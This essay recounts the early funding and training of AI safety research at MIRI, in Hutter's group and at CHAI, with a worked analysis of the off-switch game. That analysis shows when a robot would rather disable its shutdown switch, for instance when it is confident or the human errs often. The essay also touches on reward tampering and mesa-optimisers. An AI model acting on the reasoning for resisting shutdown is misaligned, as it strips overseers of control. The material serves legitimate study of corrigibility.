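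*Inductive Coherence* drew milder criticism. Its method takes a statement and a number *n* and gives the statement a probability that converges as *n* grows. But the computing time grows doubly exponentially with *n*, and one reviewer suspected that there was no way to tell how close an early estimate was to the limit. This reviewer called MIRI's researchers smart but said they had "no real computer science sensibilities", and warned that this judgment came from a quick look at a few papers. One of Open Philanthropy's own advisors found the paper much better written than most conference submissions.

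Open Philanthropy then asked its advisors how much work the results represented altogether. It summarized their view as roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors would have expected substantially more from a student with a supervisor.

The comparison is a little odd because Garrabrant, the first author of two of the four written papers, already had a doctorate. But it was in combinatorics, and it did not prevent mistakes in a paper on online learning, the branch of machine learning that covers this kind of prediction. Garrabrant seems to have needed advice from someone senior in online learning, which a doctorate provides only when the supervisor works on the same subject as the student.

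The review also criticized MIRI's choice of problems. Most of the advisors did not think solving them was crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about the problems' relevance particularly tentative.

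The research would have met the same objection even with better supervision. The complaint most relevant to a PhD pipeline was that MIRI's staff, apart from Taylor, had "very little hands-on experience with machine learning". Open Philanthropy thought safety research would probably work best in close contact with the latest machine learning.

### How far to trust the comparison

The comparison summarizes expert opinion; nobody tested it by giving MIRI's problems to students, with or without supervisors. The range of one to three years is wide, and the advisors did not estimate how much more a supervised student would do.

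Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what the next person MIRI hired might contribute, and to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped with. This makes the review more useful as a test of how well newcomers were doing, but less useful as a measure of MIRI's best work. MIRI had also listed a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, which Soares thought had at least a 40% chance of impressing outside reviewers, but the review did not include it.

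Before the reviews came in, Soares gave Open Philanthropy his forecasts of what the outside reviewers would think:

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Sound but not very interesting |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Adds little, with gaps in the proof |
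| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

Soares was right that the reviews would be lukewarm overall. MIRI had said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, unless they had much more time to talk with its staff. If so, their lack of enthusiasm is weak evidence of how much progress MIRI had made. But Soares gave the theorem-prover paper only a 10% chance of a good review, and he said he would be quite surprised if anyone found *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. The gaps in that paper's proof are better evidence of a problem than the reviewers' lack of enthusiasm, because MIRI's unusual aims do not explain them.

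The reviewers also had a different idea of good research from MIRI's. All four technical advisors had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which stays much closer to ordinary machine learning than MIRI's work does. Several reviewers complained that MIRI's algorithms were far too slow to use. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The best existing theories of ideal reasoning describe methods that no computer could carry out, so he considered even an impractically slow algorithm progress.

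Eliezer Yudkowsky had gone further in an email that Soares published with his reply. Yudkowsky thought progress in AI safety mostly meant making vague worries clear enough to work on. People had long joked that it might be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch. FHI's Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to make an AI indifferent to being switched off. The proposal completely failed, but it turned the joke into a research problem. Yudkowsky expected the most useful ideas to be so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

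There is some truth to this, but a simple idea that leads nowhere would get the same reaction. The difference is in what comes of the idea, and here MIRI had a good reply. MIRI (2016) said that *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* had led directly to logical induction. One paper had a simple way of respecting logical links between statements, and the other had a simple way of learning from patterns. The two methods were incompatible, and the attempt to combine them produced a more general method that could do both. MIRI thought most of the criticisms were reasonable, but was more confident than the reviewers that the earlier papers had been steps in the right direction. It acknowledged that it might have explained them badly.

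Some of MIRI's donors thought the comparison with a student was unfair. One donor thought MIRI's output might match that of some of the most talented mathematics doctoral students they knew at Oxford. This donor wanted MIRI to get more credit for stating the problems in technical terms, since solving them may be easy after that. The donor also argued that students progress faster when filling in the details of an established field than when laying the foundations of a new one, though supervision might have made MIRI's writing clearer.

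Logical uncertainty, as MIRI understood it, was a new field, and few professors, if any, could have supervised a thesis on it. But online learning was already an established field, and people who worked in it could have helped with *Asymptotic Convergence*. The reviewers also judged the papers on more than the difficulty of the proofs. The harshest outside review of *Inductive Coherence* was mostly about whether its definitions suited the problem.

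Other readers judged MIRI more harshly than Open Philanthropy had. They doubted that MIRI's trouble was just poor communication, because even Dewey had not been convinced after spending so much time on its agenda.

### The grants of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. After the review, it gave $500,000 for one year, which was MIRI's largest grant at that point. Open Philanthropy said it could have made a case for any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year. It chose an amount close to what it expected to give stronger academic researchers, though not the very strongest.

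Open Philanthropy had several reasons to fund MIRI despite the reviews. MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention. Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its own verdict on MIRI's research and thought the research might improve, especially as some staff were starting to work on machine learning. Finally, it thought MIRI would increase the number of researchers who thought carefully about AI safety, mostly without taking them from places where they might do more good, such as the top AI laboratories.

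Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years. Instead, it renewed its support in 2017 with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It explained that an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

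Most of the technical advisors' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from other work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy also said it would not normally make such a large grant based on one review.

The renewal shows that a group without doctoral supervision could produce work that a leading machine learning researcher admired. But Garrabrant and Critch, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, already had doctorates when MIRI hired them.

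Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI planned to spend the money mostly on salaries for researchers, support staff and research engineers.

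## Safety research and safety-minded students already in universities

Before 2016, universities already had a few doctoral students who took the risks of advanced AI seriously. Six of them later became well known in AI safety:

| Student and year of thesis | Supervisor | Thesis subject | About AI safety? | Deep learning? | First job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, 2008 | Marcus Hutter, Lugano | Theory of ideally intelligent machines | Only in the closing discussion | No | Postdoctoral researcher, University College London |
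| Jan Leike, 2016 | Marcus Hutter, Australian National University | Theory of learning by trial and error | No | No | FHI |
| Paul Christiano, 2017 | Umesh Vazirani, Berkeley | Learning from users who may lie | Not directly | No | OpenAI |
| Jacob Steinhardt, 2018 | Percy Liang, Stanford | Learning from corrupted data | Not directly | No | Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, then professor at Berkeley |
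| Tom Everitt, 2018 | Marcus Hutter, Australian National University | Safety of highly general AI | Yes | No | DeepMind |
| David Krueger, 2021 | Aaron Courville, Montreal | How deep networks cope with new data | Partly | Yes | Assistant professor, Cambridge |

Only Everitt wrote a thesis mainly about safety. Krueger, the last to finish, was the only one who wrote his on deep learning. The table leaves out people who dropped the subject or left research, because they are hard to trace. It shows that a student worried about AI safety could finish a doctorate, but not how many tried.

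### Krueger in Montreal

In late 2012, Krueger was giving up on a career in music and could not decide what to study in graduate school. He watched Geoffrey Hinton's lectures on neural networks in a free online course and saw that deep learning worked. He had thought human-level AI was at least a century away, but now it seemed more like a couple of decades. In 2013 he began a master's degree in Montreal, with Yoshua Bengio as one of his supervisors.

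At first Krueger kept fairly quiet about extinction. The first conversation he remembers was over drinks, when a labmate asked what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger said that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. They also seemed surprised that he had a view at all.

The subject of AI risk became harder to avoid after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Bengio went on Radio Canada to play down the danger, then emailed the group's mailing list about the appearance, attaching an article that criticized an open letter from FLI. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread got 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In person, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent.

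As a master's student, Krueger argued at length with Bengio, one of the most eminent people in the field, and still went on to a doctorate in the same department. Bengio later sat on the jury for his thesis. By Krueger's account, Bengio fairly quickly went from calling the worry nonsense to thinking that a few people should probably work on it. But Krueger has also told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction was a "taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. His own career is only weak evidence that this fear was unfounded, since a student who liked arguing less would probably have kept quiet.

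By 2016 the mockery had mostly given way to politeness. When Krueger told people he met at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. Stuart Russell's public warnings did not help much in Montreal, where people associated him with an older kind of AI.

Krueger's thesis, *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2021), collects four papers. He presents all of them as relevant to alignment but says that relevance was not his main reason for choosing the projects. In retrospect, he thought each had probably made some progress on alignment.

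One of the four, on "risk extrapolation", addresses distributional shift, a problem described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. If a network learns to recognize handwritten digits from images in which certain colours usually go with certain digits, it may rely on the colour and fail when the colours change. Krueger and his colleagues trained a network on several sets of images in which the strength of the link between colour and digit varied, and penalized it for doing better on some sets than on others. A network that relies on colour makes more errors on some sets than on others, so the penalty pushes it to use shape instead. The method worked on the coloured digits, but on a broader set of benchmarks it did about as well as ordinary training.

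A safety researcher could use this result, including the disappointing part, and Krueger had the training to produce it. But his laboratory did not choose projects for their value to safety. He did some work aimed more directly at safety during his doctorate but left it out of his thesis.

### Steinhardt and Christiano

Steinhardt worked on safety alongside his doctorate at Stanford. His student web page lists part-time consulting for Open Philanthropy and a June 2015 essay on the long-term and short-term challenges of making AI systems safe. His main research interest was learning algorithms that are reliable and easy for people to reason about.

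His thesis, *Robust learning* (2018), studies what an algorithm can still learn when some of its data is wrong, perhaps because an attacker put it there. The central idea is "resilience". A set of data points is resilient if removing any small fraction of them barely moves the average. If the good data is resilient and an attacker adds some bad points, the algorithm looks for any large resilient set within the mixture. That set must share most of its points with the good data, so both averages must be close to the average of the shared points and to each other. The attacker can therefore do only limited damage, even if the algorithm never identifies the bad points.

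This is statistics, and it would be useful even with no prospect of superintelligence. It also provides a guarantee that holds against the worst case, which a safety researcher would want. Steinhardt applied the same approach to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model, in work with Liang and Aditi Raghunathan.

Christiano's supervisor at Berkeley was a theoretical computer scientist, and his thesis, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), is almost entirely mathematics. It opens with a marketplace that recommends merchants likely to get good reviews. When a dishonest merchant pays for fake reviews, the algorithm starts recommending that merchant. The algorithm has met its objective, but the result harms honest customers and is not what the designer wanted. This is close to the definition of an alignment failure, although Christiano presents it as a problem for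 online services.

Christiano measures the harm by "regret", which is how much worse the honest users do than if they had all followed the best single strategy from the start. If a fraction α of the users are manipulative and each user makes *k* decisions, the manipulators add regret of roughly √(*k*α) per user. With 1% of users manipulative, that is about one unit of regret over a hundred decisions and ten units over ten thousand, ignoring constant factors, so the average harm per decision shrinks towards zero as users make more decisions. Christiano gets much better bounds when the algorithm also knows who is friends with whom, because honest people tend to have few dishonest friends.

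The subject was online learning, the branch of machine learning in which reviewers had found gaps in MIRI's *Asymptotic Convergence* paper. Christiano had exactly that expertise, already cared about AI safety, and was studying at Berkeley, where MIRI had its office. He collaborated with MIRI's staff, and his publications include a game theory paper with Fallenstein and Taylor, but as an occasional co-author he had no duty to check his colleagues' drafts.

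Both students contributed directly to the shift toward empirical safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists university affiliations for two of its six authors, Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley.

Still, students like these did not amount to a pipeline. Each had found a supervisor whose existing subject was close enough to safety to be worth learning. The supervisor could judge the statistics or the proofs, but had not set up a group to work on the risk of losing control of AI. When such a student left, the next one would not necessarily share that concern, and a new student who did would have had to know which laboratories to look in.

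Safety-minded people in universities did not always know about one another. Krueger long thought he was the first person to enter AI largely because he feared human extinction. He later learned that Owain Evans, his supervisor during an internship, had done so a couple of years earlier.

Even students who wanted to train successors could not do so for years. Steinhardt finished his PhD in 2018, in his sixth year, and joined Berkeley's statistics faculty in autumn 2019. A student who started a five-year PhD with him then would have finished in 2024. The students of the early 2010s therefore could not have trained a second generation of AI safety researchers before 2018, whatever subject they had chosen.

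### Marcus Hutter's students

Hutter came closer to running a pipeline. Three of the six students in the table were his, and they worked on a common theory.

The theory is about an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2^−*n*, so that simpler explanations count for more, and drops any program that gets an observation wrong. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the remaining programs. Nobody can build AIXI because it needs infinite computing power, but mathematicians can prove things about it, and so about one kind of superintelligent machine, before any such machine exists.

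Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, turned the theory into a measure of intelligence. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all suitable computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. An agent gets a high score by collecting reward almost everywhere, whatever the reward happens to be. This is a very pure form of the score-maximizer that worried Karnofsky.

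Legg asks in the last few pages of his thesis whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. The rest of it is about what such machines would be and what limits they would face.

Legg's thesis also gives an example of good doctoral supervision. He thanks Hutter for always going through his work carefully and giving detailed feedback, which he notes not every graduate student gets. A colleague, Alexey Chernov, encouraged him to develop a few short proofs into a full paper, which Legg calls a turning point. For another chapter, Legg checked the proofs in a stack of Hutter's handwritten derivations, picked the most promising derivation, programmed it and tested it against the standard method. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded Legg's research, and he notes that many funders would not have supported anything so speculative.

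Legg then got a postdoctoral position at University College London and a $10,000 prize from the Canadian counterpart of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), according to a biography in Upcoming's *machine super intelligence* (2009). He co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Leike wrote his thesis on how well agents like AIXI can learn, and soon moved to FHI and then to DeepMind. Everitt made safety his main subject, including how an agent might tamper with its own reward. His thesis was about the dangers of AI, which Legg's had covered in a few closing pages ten years earlier. In 2018 Everitt, Gary Lea and Hutter published a review of research on the safety of highly general AI, which is listed in ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus*.

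Hutter could also recruit through teaching, which MIRI and FHI could not do in the same way. At the Australian National University he taught *Advanced Topics in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a for-credit course for undergraduates and graduate students in computer science, mathematics and statistics. Students could discover the subject there even if they had not read blogs about superintelligence.

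Hutter's group is therefore a counterexample to the claim that AI safety had no doctoral training before 2018. Its students learned a shared body of theory from an attentive supervisor and got jobs where they could use it.

It was very small, though. Hutter's *Complete SiteMap* lists two PhD positions, filled in 2003 and 2006, and four postdoctoral positions between 2003 and 2009. The group was larger later, in Australia, but still depended on one professor. Hutter's *HomePage* records that he postponed PhD scholarships in 2018 and moved to DeepMind in 2019. His *Available Jobs and Student Projects* page says he can no longer hire at the university and can co-supervise new doctoral students only in exceptional circumstances.

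Hutter's three best-known students had also gone to industry. This helped DeepMind's safety work, but it meant that AI companies were hiring people who might have trained the next students. None of the three had become a professor who could take over the group when Hutter left.

The group also taught mathematics more than experiments. Legg tested his learning rule on small artificial problems, and studying AIXI did not require a deep learning laboratory. The group's graduates still learned other methods. Leike and Legg were both among Christiano's co-authors on the 2017 work that trained deep learning systems from human ratings, which suggests that a theoretical doctorate was no great obstacle for people this able.

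### Leech's estimate of what universities contributed

A search for safety-minded students misses professors who were doing work useful to AI safety for other reasons. Farquhar had left such work out of the count of the field's funding. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, tried to estimate how much of it there was.

Leech compared it with what he called "EA safety", meaning work by independent researchers and at organisations such as MIRI, FHI and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.) Perhaps a third of that work took place at universities, but Leech counted it all as EA safety to avoid counting any twice.

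The relevant share of academic AI research, SR, is

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where

- C is the share of AI research that tries to make systems more capable;
- S is the share that deals with the safety of present systems;
- CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps with the safety of present systems;
- SL is the share of research on present safety that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI.

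The first term covers capabilities research that helps safety indirectly, and the second covers research that was about safety from the start. Leech multiplied the result by the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he estimated at 84,000 to 103,000. He then discounted the total by 80%, counting five units of this neighbouring work as one unit of work aimed directly at the long-term problem.

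With made-up values of 90% for C, 2% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL, the relevant share is 0.65%, or 585 people out of 90,000, who count as 117 after the discount. Leech cited a review of the field that found about 110 AI researchers who had published in 2019, most of them in or near EA safety, so the two groups would be about the same size. But if SL is 1% instead of 10%, the 117 falls to 12. The estimate depends heavily on how much work on present systems carries over to much more advanced ones, which nobody had measured.

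Leech was highly confident that academics made a notable contribution, but had low confidence in his specific figures. He thought they were conservative because they left out industry, every subject other than computer science, and some advantages of universities, such as having many more senior researchers. EA safety, by contrast, seemed short of people who could guide and train juniors.

Leech found the relevant subjects using Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which considers how technical AI research could better serve humanity's survival. By then Critch was at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Krueger was in Montreal. One of the subjects was transparency, which means letting people see what a trained system has learned. Academics were already studying it heavily, and six of eleven alignment proposals in a recent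 survey relied on it.

His examples are better evidence than his model. They include:

- AIXI, from 2000;
- inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what someone wants from how they behave, developed from 2004;
- TAMER, a 2009 method in which a person trains a system by giving it feedback;
- adversarial training, from 2015, which makes a system more robust by training it on inputs chosen to fool it.

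All of these began before 2016, so safety researchers could have drawn on them when the field was small. Inverse reinforcement learning and learning from feedback both became central to later alignment work. Universities clearly had useful ideas and people who understood them, whatever one thinks of the 80%.

A commenter called Buck was the first to reply to Leech, and gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. Buck thought that alignment probably needs really focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will mostly not help with its core problems. Buck guessed that EA safety did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which would call for a much larger discount than 80%.

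Buck also used Leech's own examples to argue against him. Leech had found nine relevant academic contributions over about two decades, and then said that two pieces of EA safety research from the previous year or so seemed more significant than any of them. One of these was about mesa-optimisers, trained systems that pursue their own goals, which may differ from those they were trained on. Someone improving a robot's performance might never think to look for this sort of problem. Leech answered that he had listed only what he happened to come across, and that someone who knew the field better would find more.

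The two of them also disagreed about advisers. Buck doubted that senior academics would have useful advice on how to do safety research, and had the impression that most people doing it in universities had advisers without much insight into long-term alignment. This was true of Krueger's doctorate. But an adviser with no view on superintelligence can still point out a gap in a proof or a missing baseline.

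Other commenters objected that much academic research speeds up AI at least as much as it makes AI safer. One pointed out that almost any cause looks less neglected if research in neighbouring fields counts as work on it. Animal welfare, for example, would seem well covered because so many academics study animals.

Leech later judged that the exercise's numbers were wrong but its argument was sound. That seems fair if the argument is only that the academic contribution was well above zero. Another commenter, Vojta, asked how much less useful work on a relevant topic is when the researcher doesn't know about the danger, and would not have been surprised by any answer from 10% to 98%. Vojta added that if the loss is near the upper end, there is a great deal to gain from giving academics already in these fields a reason to care about the danger.

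## The Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016 with eight professors, whereas Marcus Hutter's group depended on one. Its director, Stuart Russell, had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks and was already advising MIRI. Conn (2016) reported in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that Russell hoped to find good PhD students and postdoctoral researchers and "to start training the researchers who will take this forward".

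### The 2016 grant

Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, the investigators were:

- at Berkeley, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan in computer science, and Tom Griffiths in psychology and cognitive science;
- at Cornell, the computer scientists Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern;
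- at Michigan, the computer scientists Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja.

Seven of the eight were computer science professors, so they could take on doctoral students in the departments where machine learning researchers train. Abbeel had also pioneered deep reinforcement learning for robots, in which a deep network learns to control the robot by trial and error.

Open Philanthropy expected the centre to make it much easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety, discuss it and perhaps make a career of it. It thought people already working on safety might be able to spend more time on it and do better research. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure AI safety's place within machine learning.

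Open Philanthropy's early research into how philanthropists build new fields also supported funding a centre, because successful efforts had very often paid for new academic centres. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since unsuccessful efforts may have paid for centres too. Open Philanthropy also wanted to support Russell himself, because it knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI.

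Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of this money was already committed or soon would be, and Russell did not plan to announce a centre without much more. He had also applied for $7 million to $10 million over ten years from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of computer science. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for an answer, because competition for those grants was stiff and the decision was many months away. It also thought long-term support would help Russell recruit; five years of funding can cover most of a student's doctorate.

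The grant came to about $1.1 million a year. Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year.

Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast with the grant, giving a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation. The grant covered little more than half of the $2 million, so the forecast depended partly on Russell's ability to raise money elsewhere.

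The grant page does not record how the forecast turned out, but Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2021. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists the renewal in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* as $11,955,246 over five years, a figure updated in 2024. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the original rate. A funder would be unlikely to increase its support this much for a centre its advisors thought poorly of, so CHAI probably had the hoped-for reputation by then. The renewal does not show what CHAI was spending in August 2018.

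### How students joined, trained and got paid

Most students got in by applying to Berkeley in the usual way. Several CHAI professors sat on the admissions committee of the Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR), the larger group that houses the centre. Russell (2020) writes in *Progress Report* that the committee saw more and more applicants mention CHAI in their statements. Six new PhD students came to study with Russell and Dragan in autumn 2020, a record for the centre.

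Other students were already at Berkeley when they changed direction. Rohin Shah started a doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis, or getting computers to write programs. He became convinced that AI safety mattered, joined CHAI in 2017, in his fourth year, and finished in 2020 without restarting his doctorate. Jaime Fernández Fisac, a robotics student, became interested through a graduate course on human-compatible AI that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016, before the centre existed.

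People also entered CHAI through internships, usually about seven a year according to Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, which says the interns included people with technical jobs who wanted to move into safety research. At least three interns, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein and Michelle Li, later returned as doctoral students, according to CHAI's *Our People*. Before joining CHAI, Daniel Filan had worked with Hutter and Tom Everitt on whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own goals to make them easier to achieve.

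Students at CHAI often had more than one supervisor. Dragan, Abbeel and Russell jointly advised both Shah and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who wrote much of the centre's early theory. CHAI held a technical seminar and an interdisciplinary seminar every week. Students could also take or help teach its graduate courses, which by 2020 included one on safety and control for highly general AI and another that Russell taught with two philosophers and an economist. Senior students chose and mentored the interns, which gave them practice at supervising before they had students of their own.

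The students thought the informal side mattered more. They valued mentoring one another, working alongside the rest of BAIR, and being free to choose research for moral reasons. Ordinary machine learning doctorates rarely offer that freedom, which could help students learn which safety experiments are worth running. Adam Gleave, who later urged more people in AI safety to do a PhD, did his own at CHAI, so his good opinion of doctorates comes partly from an unusually favourable example.

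CHAI relied mainly on gifts, but its students were paid from several sources. The acknowledgments of Hadfield-Menell's best-known paper list support from CHAI, Open Philanthropy, FLI, a Berkeley centre for research on self-driving cars, and the NSF, which also paid for his graduate fellowship. Later students won fellowships from the Hertz Foundation and the US Department of Defense. This outside money mattered because Open Philanthropy's first grant, divided among the 25 or so doctoral students CHAI had in 2020, would have given each about $44,000 a year and left nothing for staff or postdoctoral researchers. In November 2019, Open Philanthropy gave another $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*.

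People who were not students could attend CHAI's annual workshop, which grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it moved online. A little over half of the 2020 participants said they had made significant changes to their work because of it. This figure may overstate the workshop's effect, because participants were judging their own behaviour and CHAI had chosen most of them on the recommendation of earlier guests.

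### The off-switch game

CHAI's early research was mostly theoretical. Russell wanted to replace what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective set by its designers. In his alternative, the machine is designed to help people achieve their goals, but it treats those goals as uncertain and learns about them from people's behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan turned this into a mathematical game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. This gives the robot a reason to learn by watching the human, and the human a reason to teach.

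The same four researchers then applied the idea to switching a machine off. A machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off because, as Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Earlier attempts at MIRI and FHI could at best make the machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looked for conditions under which the machine would prefer to leave the switch alone.

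In their game, a robot is considering an action that has some value U to a human. U may be negative. The human knows U, and the robot knows only how likely its possible values are. The robot moves first and has three options:

- take the action at once, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

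A rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. If the robot doesn't wait, the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0, its average can't be smaller than the average of either. So

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

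and the robot never loses by waiting.

Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| Robot's choice | Result if U = +10 | Result if U = −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Although the robot thinks the action is probably good, letting the human decide is worth three times as much as going ahead. The extra 4 comes entirely from the 40% of cases in which the human stops a harmful action. If the robot were certain that U was +10, waiting and acting would both be worth 10.

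This assumes that the human is rational and knows U. Suppose instead that the human makes the right decision with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, waiting is worth 10q − 4. If the human is right 90% of the time, waiting is worth 5, still much better than the 2 from disabling the switch and acting. At 60% the two options are equal, and below that the robot does better to disable the switch and act. A robot that is certain the action is good should disable the switch if there is any chance that the human will wrongly press it.

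Sometimes people would want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

They also worked out the general case in which the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is

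Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises as U increases. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows when the robot is more uncertain or the human is better at telling good actions from bad ones. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. The robot leaves the switch alone as long as the first term is larger.

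A designer should not simply make the robot very uncertain, because a robot that is less sure than the evidence warrants will make worse choices and so be less useful. In the paper's simulations, this loss rose more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from, and a capable AI system would have a great many.

The result also depends on the robot being able to learn about U only from the human's decision. If it could learn about U some other way, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. The model also covers only one decision, while a real system would make many. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), recast the problem as a standard game of incomplete information, in which chance picks the value of the action at the start.

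The most serious limitation is that a robot can still resist being switched off if badly chosen initial beliefs lead it to think, mistakenly, that it understands human preferences perfectly. Russell acknowledged this in 2020 and claimed only that the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem. The argument is weakest when the robot is confidently wrong, which is when people would most need to switch it off.

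Even so, the theory was useful. Its main theorem closely resembles a familiar result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off in expectation, so other AI researchers could check it quickly. The paper appeared in 2017 at one of the main AI conferences. Its simplicity fits Yudkowsky's prediction that good ideas in AI safety would look obvious afterwards, and reviewers had much less trouble with its familiar framework than with MIRI's papers.

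CHAI can take only some of the credit for the paper. Hadfield-Menell had started his doctorate in 2013, and FLI had already funded the group's work. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, the first version went online on 24 November 2016, less than three months after the centre's launch. The grant did more for the research that followed.

### From theory to deep learning experiments

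Some of the next papers extended the theory. "Inverse reward design", from 2017, deals with a designer who writes a reward with only certain situations in mind. The robot treats that reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, but less reliable evidence in situations unlike those in training. For example, a robot trained on grass and dirt would be unsure whether lava was harmless if the reward never mentioned it, so it would go around.

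CHAI also finished some mathematics begun at MIRI. Researchers at MIRI had conjectured that two computer programs with limited computing power could cooperate by reading each other's code, each cooperating because it could prove that the other would, but they had found this hard to state rigorously enough for peer review. Andrew Critch worked out a version at MIRI and took it through review at CHAI, where he became the first research scientist in March 2018. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019. Academic affiliation evidently helped this work too, although the work had nothing to do with training neural networks.

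Deep learning experiments became prominent at CHAI in 2019, about three years after its launch. Students released *Adversarial Policies*, with Gleave as first author, about two years after he had started his doctorate. Gleave and his co-authors trained opponents specifically to beat agents that had learned by deep reinforcement learning to control simulated bodies. The agents had looked robust in other kinds of tests, but some opponents won by making them fail with seemingly random behavior. This was experimental evidence for the long-held view at CHAI that a system can seem reliable and still have a serious hidden fault.

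Micah Carroll, then a CHAI intern, led another group, which included Shah, in studying how to train AI systems to cooperate with people. This and several related projects tested the theory of helpful robots on real humans, whereas the off-switch game had needed only an imaginary human who made sensible decisions. According to Russell, the projects confirmed that people are more complicated than the simple models assume, but also that progress is possible.

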